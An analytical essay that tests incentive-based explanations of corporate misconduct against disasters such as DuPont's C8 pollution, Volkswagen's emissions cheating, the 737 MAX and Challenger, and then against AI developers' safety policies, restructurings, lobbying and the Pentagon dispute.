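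The executives had three options: stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but stopping would have put annual profits of $100m–$200m at risk. An incinerator would have cost only $1m to build and $1m a year to run. They carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled its production.

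Shapira and Zingales put the total cost of the incinerator at $18.8m in 1984 money. They compare this with what DuPont eventually paid, reduced to its value in 1984. A company can invest money until it has to pay, so a distant penalty costs it less than an immediate one. They used a rate of 9.8% a year, the return on short-term US government debt at the time. At that rate, the main payments come to roughly the following:

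| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with people who drank the water, 2005 | $107m | $15m |
| Health study and medical monitoring, 2005 | $350m | $49m |
| Settlement with the EPA, 2005 | $16.5m | $2m |
| Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits, 2017 | $670m | $31m |

The total is close to $100m. A manager who cared only about shareholders and foresaw these payments exactly would therefore have built the incinerator only if the chance of having to make them was above about 19% (18.8/100). Including any loss of reputation would lower this threshold.

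The threshold depends heavily on the delay. If the executives had expected the same payments ten years sooner, the payments would have been worth about $250m in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth building at any chance above 7% or 8%. The estimated cost of the incinerator also seems rather high, because it is roughly the cost of running one for ever. Running it only until 2013 would have cost about $15m, which brings the threshold down to about 15% with the original delay.

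Shapira and Zingales can't tell what probability the executives had in mind, but they argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events. A farmer whose cattle had died used a family connection to find an excellent lawyer, who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The claimants' lawyers spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to six diseases. Even if each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

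But this is the probability of only one way DuPont could have incurred a large penalty, and there may have been others. 3M also knew a good deal about C8, and an employee of either company could have gone to a newspaper. DuPont's overall chance of having to pay must have been higher, but it may still have been below 19%, especially as chemical companies had been reporting very few risks. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

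An outsider in 1984 could have predicted some of this from American law, which presumed that chemicals already on the market were safe unless there was evidence of substantial risk, and relied on companies to supply that evidence. Companies therefore had a reason to avoid looking for it. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study C8 further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". But an outsider couldn't have made the calculation about the incinerator, because only DuPont knew that C8 was in the water and what burning it would cost. DuPont was also famous for taking care of the environment. Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because standard theories suggest that such a company is unlikely to cause serious harm.

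The documents don't show why the executives chose as they did. The memo on the meeting omitted important findings about C8, and its author recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels was not a health hazard. Some executives may have gambled on not getting caught, while others may have believed the reassuring summary. The calculation shows that continuing to pollute may well have been the most profitable choice, whether or not anyone at the meeting had worked this out.

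### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly during them. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Carmakers had an obvious reason to weaken emissions controls on the road. Weaker controls can save fuel and make parts last longer, and regulators mostly tested cars in laboratories, using a procedure that engineers knew. The incentive was similar in the American counties where the air was cleaner on days when monitors were running.

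The penalty was much harder to predict. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled American accusations of a similar trick. They paid civil fines of $83.4m on about 1.3 million engines, or $64 each, although they also had to spend much more on making engines cleaner. Cheating would have looked cheap to anyone who expected Volkswagen to be fined at the same rate, because it would have owed only about $32m for the roughly 500,000 cars it sold in the United States. The legal maximum in 2015 was $37,500 a car, which would have come to nearly $19bn. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30bn worldwide.

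In Europe, an incentive explanation would have correctly predicted dirty exhausts across most of the industry. After the scandal, Britain's transport department tested popular diesel cars on the road and found that the newest emitted about six times the laboratory limit on average. But it found no software like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars. Many of them instead relied on loopholes in the rules, for instance by reducing pollution controls in cool weather and saying that this protected the engine. So incentives predicted the pollution much better than the method. (Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later paid to settle American accusations about hidden software, so Volkswagen may have been less unusual than it first appeared.)

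Volkswagen cheated in America partly because it wanted to sell far more diesel cars there, where limits on nitrogen oxides were much stricter than in Europe. An outsider could have seen that this put it under more pressure than a company selling only petrol cars.

The rest comes from the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. In 2006, supervisors in engine development realised that they couldn't design a diesel that would meet the new American standards and attract enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi, another company in the group. Some engineers objected and went to a more senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Years later, when parts in some cars were wearing out, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made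 the software better at recognising tests by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

The 2006 meeting was a chance to stop, and a different manager might have taken it. Volkswagen would then have had to delay the engine, pay for better equipment or give up some of its American sales. Its incentives explain why each option was unattractive, but they don't explain why nobody took the problem to someone with the authority to accept one, or show whether anyone tried. How much the most senior executives knew is still disputed.

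### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011, when its rival Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient version of the A320. The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

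Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to the House of Representatives transport committee's final report (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if regulators required such training. An outsider who knew this could have predicted that Boeing would play down the differences between the MAX and older 737s.

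Predicting that Boeing would sell an aircraft with a dangerous fault is much harder. Suppose avoiding simulator training was worth $1bn to Boeing across all its customers, and that two crashes would cost it $20bn, roughly what they did cost. Hiding a fault would be profitable only if the chance of such crashes was below 5%. A company that understood the fault and cared about profit would probably have fixed it, especially since the aircraft already had a second sensor that MCAS could have checked. The incentive explanation therefore depends on what the decision-makers believed about the risk.

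Regulators could have had better information about MCAS. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. They add that Boeing argued to regulators that the system had already worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about.

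Official accounts disagree about how far up Boeing the problem went. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the department stated that senior management had not facilitated this. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. The House committee blamed pressure from management and a culture of concealment. These accounts suggest different remedies. If two employees misled everyone else, another company in Boeing's position might well have avoided the crashes, but if the cause was pressure to deliver cheaply and on time, replacing the two pilots would have achieved little.

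The FAA also misjudged the risk. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Boeing had a stronger incentive to avoid accidents after the two crashes, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Nobody had made the required record of the panel's removal, so inspectors didn't know to check it. Boeing stood to gain almost nothing by leaving the bolts out, so the failure looks much more like the lost notice in the valve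 example than like a decision to take a risk for profit.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. Managers at NASA challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

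The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the rings had been damaged on earlier flights, that NASA was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule, and that managers had broken internal rules. These findings suggested that managers had knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the case because it looked like a public agency's version of corporate crime. She then studied more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

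Vaughan needed rule violations to classify the case as misconduct, so she examined the three most controversial apparent violations. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that NASA's rules had allowed all three. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters since 1977. This led to her concept of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a warning.

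NASA came to accept damage to the rings in small steps. The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the rings, but in 1981 they found damage after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, concluded that there was still a wide margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and somewhat worse damage seemed only a small change. Each decision followed the proper procedure and built on the previous one. By 1986 NASA was accepting damage that would probably have grounded the shuttle in 1981.

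On the night before the launch, the Thiokol engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at any previous launch. But gas had leaked past the rings on a warm day as well as a cold one, so NASA's managers didn't accept that cold was the cause. The commission later looked at all the earlier flights, including those with no damage, and found that the rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had compared them this way.

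Incentives alone give no clear prediction here, because the decision also depends on how likely people think an accident is. Suppose losing a shuttle would cost NASA $3bn and waiting for a warmer day would cost $1m. Launching then makes sense only if the chance of losing the shuttle is below 1 in 3,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. With these costs, someone who accepted the engineers' figure would wait, and someone who accepted the managers' figure would launch. Both figures were estimates for any flight, not specifically for a launch on an unusually cold morning.

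A harsher penalty would have had little effect on those managers. By their own estimate, waiting would have been worthwhile only if losing a shuttle cost more than $100bn. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), similarly concludes that threats of punishment depend on managers being "amoral calculators", who know that they may do harm and weigh it against the gains. Managers who see nothing wrong with what they are doing have no reason to think that the threat applies to them.

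Vaughan's evidence against deliberate rule-breaking is strong, but managers could have followed every rule and still knowingly taken a risk to avoid an embarrassing delay. Critics also point out that the engineers gave a clear warning the night before the launch, and that the launch could have waited. Schedule pressure may have affected the decision less obviously, by making managers demand stronger evidence for stopping than for going ahead. Vaughan would largely accept this, since she thinks competition for money and political support helped shape what NASA's staff considered normal.

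Her explanation gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth after a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents and concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the first. Someone who had read Vaughan's book in 1996 would have had good reason to ask which other kinds of damage NASA had got used to, though they couldn't have predicted the foam.

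### The limits of case studies

Investigators mostly study organisations in which something has gone badly wrong. Suppose they find that nine out of ten companies that had a serious leak had ignored an engineer's warning. If eight out of ten companies without a leak had also ignored one, ignored warnings would be a poor way to predict leaks. Investigators rarely subpoena the files of companies that had no accident, so the second figure is usually missing. Shapira and Zingales accept that their study of pollution by DuPont can't show how common such pollution is.

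The same problem makes it hard to say how often managers calculate. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which contained evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. This is some reason to doubt that calculation is the usual cause, although the gains from misconduct are often less clear in the public sector than in business. In a price-fixing case among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives said they had known they were breaking the law.

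Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The O-rings were among hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed the shuttle, and engineers had concerns about many of them. Anyone who reads the files after the accident knows which memos to look for. A fairer test would be to give experts all the warnings from a given year, without saying what happened next, and ask them which were most serious.

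People can misread even a document that seems to prove why a company acted as it did. In the 1970s Ford became notorious for a memo that weighed the cost of safer fuel systems against the value of the lives they would save. As the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991, Ford had prepared the memo for a regulator, and it dealt with fuel leaks when cars of any make rolled over. Many people, including some researchers, took it as proof that Ford had decided to let drivers of its Pinto burn, but the fires the Pinto was known for followed rear-end collisions.

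Companies also know that a court may read their files. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8. In 1994, executives received numbered copies of a memo on its effects and had to return them for shredding. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted documents as the American investigation approached. The statements that companies agree to in settlements have a different bias, because lawyers for both sides negotiate the wording, and the company would usually rather blame a few employees than its senior management. If a company's files contain no calculation of whether breaking the law would be profitable, it may be that nobody made one, or that somebody deliberately avoided writing it down.

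## Predictions about AI developers and what happened

Several critics of AI developers predicted the companies' behaviour in writing, so their forecasts can be tested without the hindsight that affects disaster investigations. The critics reasoned mostly from incentives. But people who model AI developers purely by their incentives disagree even about whether competition makes companies more or less careful.

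### Why a company might risk a catastrophe

The LessWrong essay *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* describes a hypothetical AI company with two options. The first carries a 10% chance that its AI destroys the world and a 90% chance that nothing happens. The second is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. Suppose the company is worth $100bn and its value is proportional to its market share. The first option then costs it $10bn on average and the second costs $20bn, so a company guided only by its finances would choose the first. It would do so for any chance of destroying the world below 20%.

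This happens because a company can't lose more than it has. Bankruptcy and the end of the world would both reduce its value to zero, so financially they are equally bad for it. Even a smaller catastrophe that did $5tn of damage would cost this company at most $100bn, however large a fine the law allowed.

The essay describes its example as oversimplified and doesn't claim that real companies behave this way. It also treats the company's financial interests as those of its owners, which isn't always right. Suppose an investor has $1m, with 5% of it in the AI company and the rest in other businesses. The gamble costs this investor $100,000 on average, because the end of the world would wipe out all the investments. Losing market share costs only $10,000. The investor should therefore prefer the safe option unless the chance of disaster is below 1%, even if the investor cares only about money.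 A founder whose whole fortune is in the company has the same financial interests as the company. So the prediction depends on who controls the company and what else they own.

Employees may also accept the gamble for reasons that have little to do with money. One reader of the essay suggested that many of them think a less responsible competitor would gain their company's power if it went bankrupt. An apparent OpenAI employee confirmed that colleagues argue this way. The same person wrote that safety research gets far more support inside the company if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

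### Two models of competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

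A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster, much as bankruptcy is for the company in the LessWrong essay.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), so the team chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more of them or when there is more enmity between them.

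The results are different if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (*μ* = 1): 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 6): 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

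Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on how far ahead it is, and more teams usually mean a smaller lead. AI developers are probably closest to this public case, because they can test each other's released models, although they keep their newest ones private.

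In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by contrast, competition generally encourages safety. One developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money. A safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from taking these customers but the industry as a whole does not, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they cooperated to maximise their joint profits.

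Suppose the agencies are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Five competing agencies would then choose about 1.9 times as much safety training as they would if they cooperated. But each would choose about 20% less than if there were only two agencies, because each has fewer sales to protect. So competition raises investment compared with cooperation, but a new competitor doesn't necessarily make the product safer. The developer may also spend too little, since it receives only part of the benefit its customers get from a safer model.

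The two models' conclusions differ because their assumptions differ about who suffers from an accident and what developers give up for safety. The market model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In it, accidents are small and frequent, customers blame the business responsible, and safety costs money. In the race model, there is one winner, a disaster hurts everyone, and safety makes a team fall behind.

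Real AI developers face both situations at once. An analyst could reasonably expect them to work hard on errors that annoy customers and neglect rare disasters that would hurt their competitors equally. This fits the account, apparently by an OpenAI employee, of which safety research gets support.

### A forecast from 2024

In July 2024, two critics of the industry made a broader forecast. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only huge technology companies and large investors can pay for it. These backers want a return and can take their money and computers to a rival. The critics concluded that only developers that behave like profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier, whatever their founders believe. They expected developers to drop safety policies that became inconvenient, escape corporate structures that limited their profits, and resist outside rules or shape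 them to their advantage.

This is Friedman's argument from selection, with investors doing the selecting. Its central claim, that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier, is hard to test because nobody knows which decisions would make an AI developer the most money. Chinese developers let people download some of their best models for free, and Elon Musk's xAI has adjusted its chatbot to suit his opinions. Either policy could eventually prove profitable, or it could lose money that investors are willing to lose. Developers have a lot of freedom to make decisions that don't maximise profit as long as investors keep covering their losses. The critics' other three predictions are easier to test.

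### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

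Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that some of the strictest safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it described as non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

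Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require the next set of safeguards. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

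Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed the thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Anthropic was in a similar position to the factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors. An outsider could have predicted this pressure from the policy alone, but not whether staff had given in to it.

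The critics' prediction fits what happened very well. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and they removed the promise before they had to give up anything to keep it. The promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, published three months after the critics' forecast, let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

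The result doesn't show that profit was the reason, though. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would have let less careful developers take the lead without persuading governments to act. Someone who cared only about safety and shared his beliefs would also have dropped the promise. His prediction is much the same as the critics'. He doesn't believe any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

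The way Anthropic made the change is slightly better evidence of its motives. Williams and Freund point out that it could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have preserved its reputation for longer. Instead, it changed the policy openly and was heavily criticised for it. A cynic could reply that a company gets less bad publicity for abandoning a promise two years early than for abandoning it on the day it falls due. Karnofsky himself argues that a last-minute change would have looked worse.

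Some readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angry because they had understood the promise as binding. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always treated such policies as a step towards regulation and had generally mentioned escape clauses, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the wrong impression. Another reader complained that people were discussing the arguments at length without mentioning that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage to one of them, stood to become extremely rich when the company went public.

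The critics underestimated what the policy would achieve while it lasted. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and customers were annoyed when the filters blocked harmless requests. But Anthropic says it could bear these burdens. The company therefore kept the safeguards it could tolerate and dropped a promise that might have stopped its business for years, which is roughly what an incentive explanation would predict.

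Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said after the change that people should notice how often his cynicism turns out to be right. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had called the policy empty before the change. The request was fair, and the 2024 critics deserve more credit because they had published their forecast beforehand.

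### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it created a business to raise money, it gave the nonprofit's board control of the business and capped investors' profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The 2024 critics took this as proof that whoever controlled the money and computers also controlled the company. They expected OpenAI to abandon what remained of its unusual structure.

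In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. As a condition of approval, the nonprofit also kept a safety committee that can stop a model's release.

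The critics were right about the cap on profits, which investors disliked and OpenAI removed. They were at best half right about control. The legal structure survived because two public officials had the power to defend it, which supports the critics' wider argument that laws restrain companies better than their own charters do. But the officials had that power only because OpenAI had started as a charity.

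It is still unclear whether the nonprofit really controls the business. Under Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, the right to appoint directors may give it little real authority if the directors depend on managers for information, or if the staff would leave rather than accept the directors' decision. The best test would be a case where the safety committee wanted to stop a profitable release and the managers disagreed.

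### Positions on AI bills

Events almost immediately supported the critics' prediction about outside rules. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

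SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements.

Anthropic's endorsement doesn't test the incentive explanation, even though the law exposes the company to fines. Anthropic had already been publishing a framework for two years, so the law cost it very little and required competitors to publish one too. The critics had predicted that developers would favour rules based on what they already did. Karnofsky considers this an advantage, saying that laws requiring existing practices are much easier to pass than laws requiring new ones. Support for a law that would have cost Anthropic a lot of money would be a better test.

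New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both praised it. But Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that it would campaign against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Donations like these are probably a better guide to what companies and their leaders want than their public statements are.

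Incentives that all AI developers share are less able to explain why the companies differ. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet they have taken different sides on regulation. Anthropic's leaders may be more worried about AI. Anthropic may also have more to gain from regulation, because it has made safety part of its brand and uses that brand to recruit staff. If so, its incentives differ from OpenAI's because its founders chose that brand, and a complete explanation would have to include their reasons.

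Even Anthropic's support for regulation has limits. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really thinks one company can't solve the problem alone, it should have pushed harder for strong regulation in early 2026. Several readers of Karnofsky's post also found Anthropic's public statements on regulation evasive.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 another critic made the stronger claim that AI developers sacrifice safety every time it seriously conflicts with gaining power or advancing the technology. The critic accepted that many employees are sincere, but argued that companies fund safety research and keep their promises when they give up little by doing so, and otherwise find reasons why the profitable choice is also the responsible one. This is a form of as-if maximisation in which companies act as if they maximise power rather than profit.

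The critic could think of only one possible exception to the theory from the previous four years, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense that was still unresolved. The critic listed the outcomes that seemed most likely, all of which would fit the theory, and two others that would count in Anthropic's favour.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion that gives the following chronology. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for national security work but still banned the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March the Defense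 Department formally declared Claude a risk to its supply chain and ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because they relied on different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the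 ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

These events can be compared with the outcomes the critic listed:

| Outcome | For or against the theory | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives in | For | No |
| Anthropic seems to win, but quietly drops its limits later | For | No |
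| The government uses emergency powers to force Anthropic to comply | For | No |
| Anthropic refuses and the government destroys it | For | No |
| Anthropic keeps the contract and its limits, and the Pentagon never wears them down | Against | No |
| The Pentagon ends the relationship at great cost to Anthropic, which remains a leading developer | Against | Yes, if the cost was great |

Anthropic is still a leading developer. In October it filed for an IPO that could be the largest in history (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Whether the prediction was right therefore depends on how much the refusal cost the company.

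The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic had signed it in July 2025, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts its value at $200m. Two weeks before the refusal, Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of $14bn. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200m in one year, that would have been less than 1.5% of revenue.

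But the threat was much larger than the contract. Hegseth at first said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If he had been able to enforce this, it could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380bn, so a 5% chance of losing the company would have been an expected loss of $19bn, almost 100 times the value of the contract. In March Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce that year's revenue by billions of dollars, though a company suing for relief has a reason to choose a high figure. Anthropic's flotation prospectus also warns that the government's attitude could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer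 relationships* (2026).

Refusing also brought benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days. Many of Anthropic's researchers had joined because of its principles, and could easily have found work elsewhere if it had given in. One reader of the critic's argument suggested that Anthropic was really protecting its power, because giving in would have shown that the government could dictate how it designed its AI.

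These explanations are plausible, but they came after the event, and a cynic could have used the contract and the threats to explain the opposite decision just as easily. The critic's original claim, that safety gives way every time, was bolder and easier to test. It didn't include Anthropic's refusal and survival among the likely outcomes. The result contradicts that claim unless Anthropic could expect to lose little by refusing, which probably wasn't the case when it made the decision.

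OpenAI's conduct also suggests that factors inside Anthropic influenced its decision. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, and after criticism it added clearer wording on surveillance. Both companies wanted the Pentagon as a customer, but only Anthropic was willing to lose it over the wording of the limits. An analyst who knew how strongly Amodei felt about the limits would have had a better chance of predicting Anthropic's decision than one who knew only the value of the contract.

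Anthropic published the version of its policy without the promise to pause on the same day that Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Karnofsky argues against pausing alone because other companies would carry on. The same was true of military work, as OpenAI soon showed, but Anthropic still refused Hegseth's demands. One possible explanation is that refusing seemed less damaging to the company than pausing. A pause might have lasted for years and ended Anthropic's position at the frontier, while its leaders may have expected the courts to limit what the government could do. Another is that they saw helping with mass surveillance as wrong in itself, but saw a pause only as a way of reducing risk, to be judged by whether it worked. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

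### The training delay of November 2026

According to one reply to the critic, developers don't much mind giving safety researchers 5% of their computers, but they hate postponing a release. If that is right, a voluntary delay is better evidence of commitment to safety than a large research budget.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model, so that it could improve security and alignment (making sure the model does what its developers intend). Smaller research projects would continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research that makes AI more capable.

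The training delay probably has little effect on the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But a delay can still be expensive for the company. If a new model would bring in an extra $1bn a month, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5bn, even if competitors reached the same capabilities at almost the same time. Testing the incentive explanation depends on the cost to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has a good estimate of it.

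Supporters of Anthropic can point out that it delayed when it was about to sell shares to the public, a time when companies normally want to appear to be growing as fast as possible. It also had no obligation to delay, because nine months earlier it had removed its promise to pause. Anyone who took that removal as proof that Anthropic would never slow down voluntarily would have been surprised.

A cynic would reply that the announcement was good publicity for a company whose brand depends on safety. Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI a few weeks before Anthropic filed to go public, and a small sacrifice makes such a call more credible. A leading developer could also benefit if everyone slowed down, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the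 company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of conviction, because companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk before selling shares.

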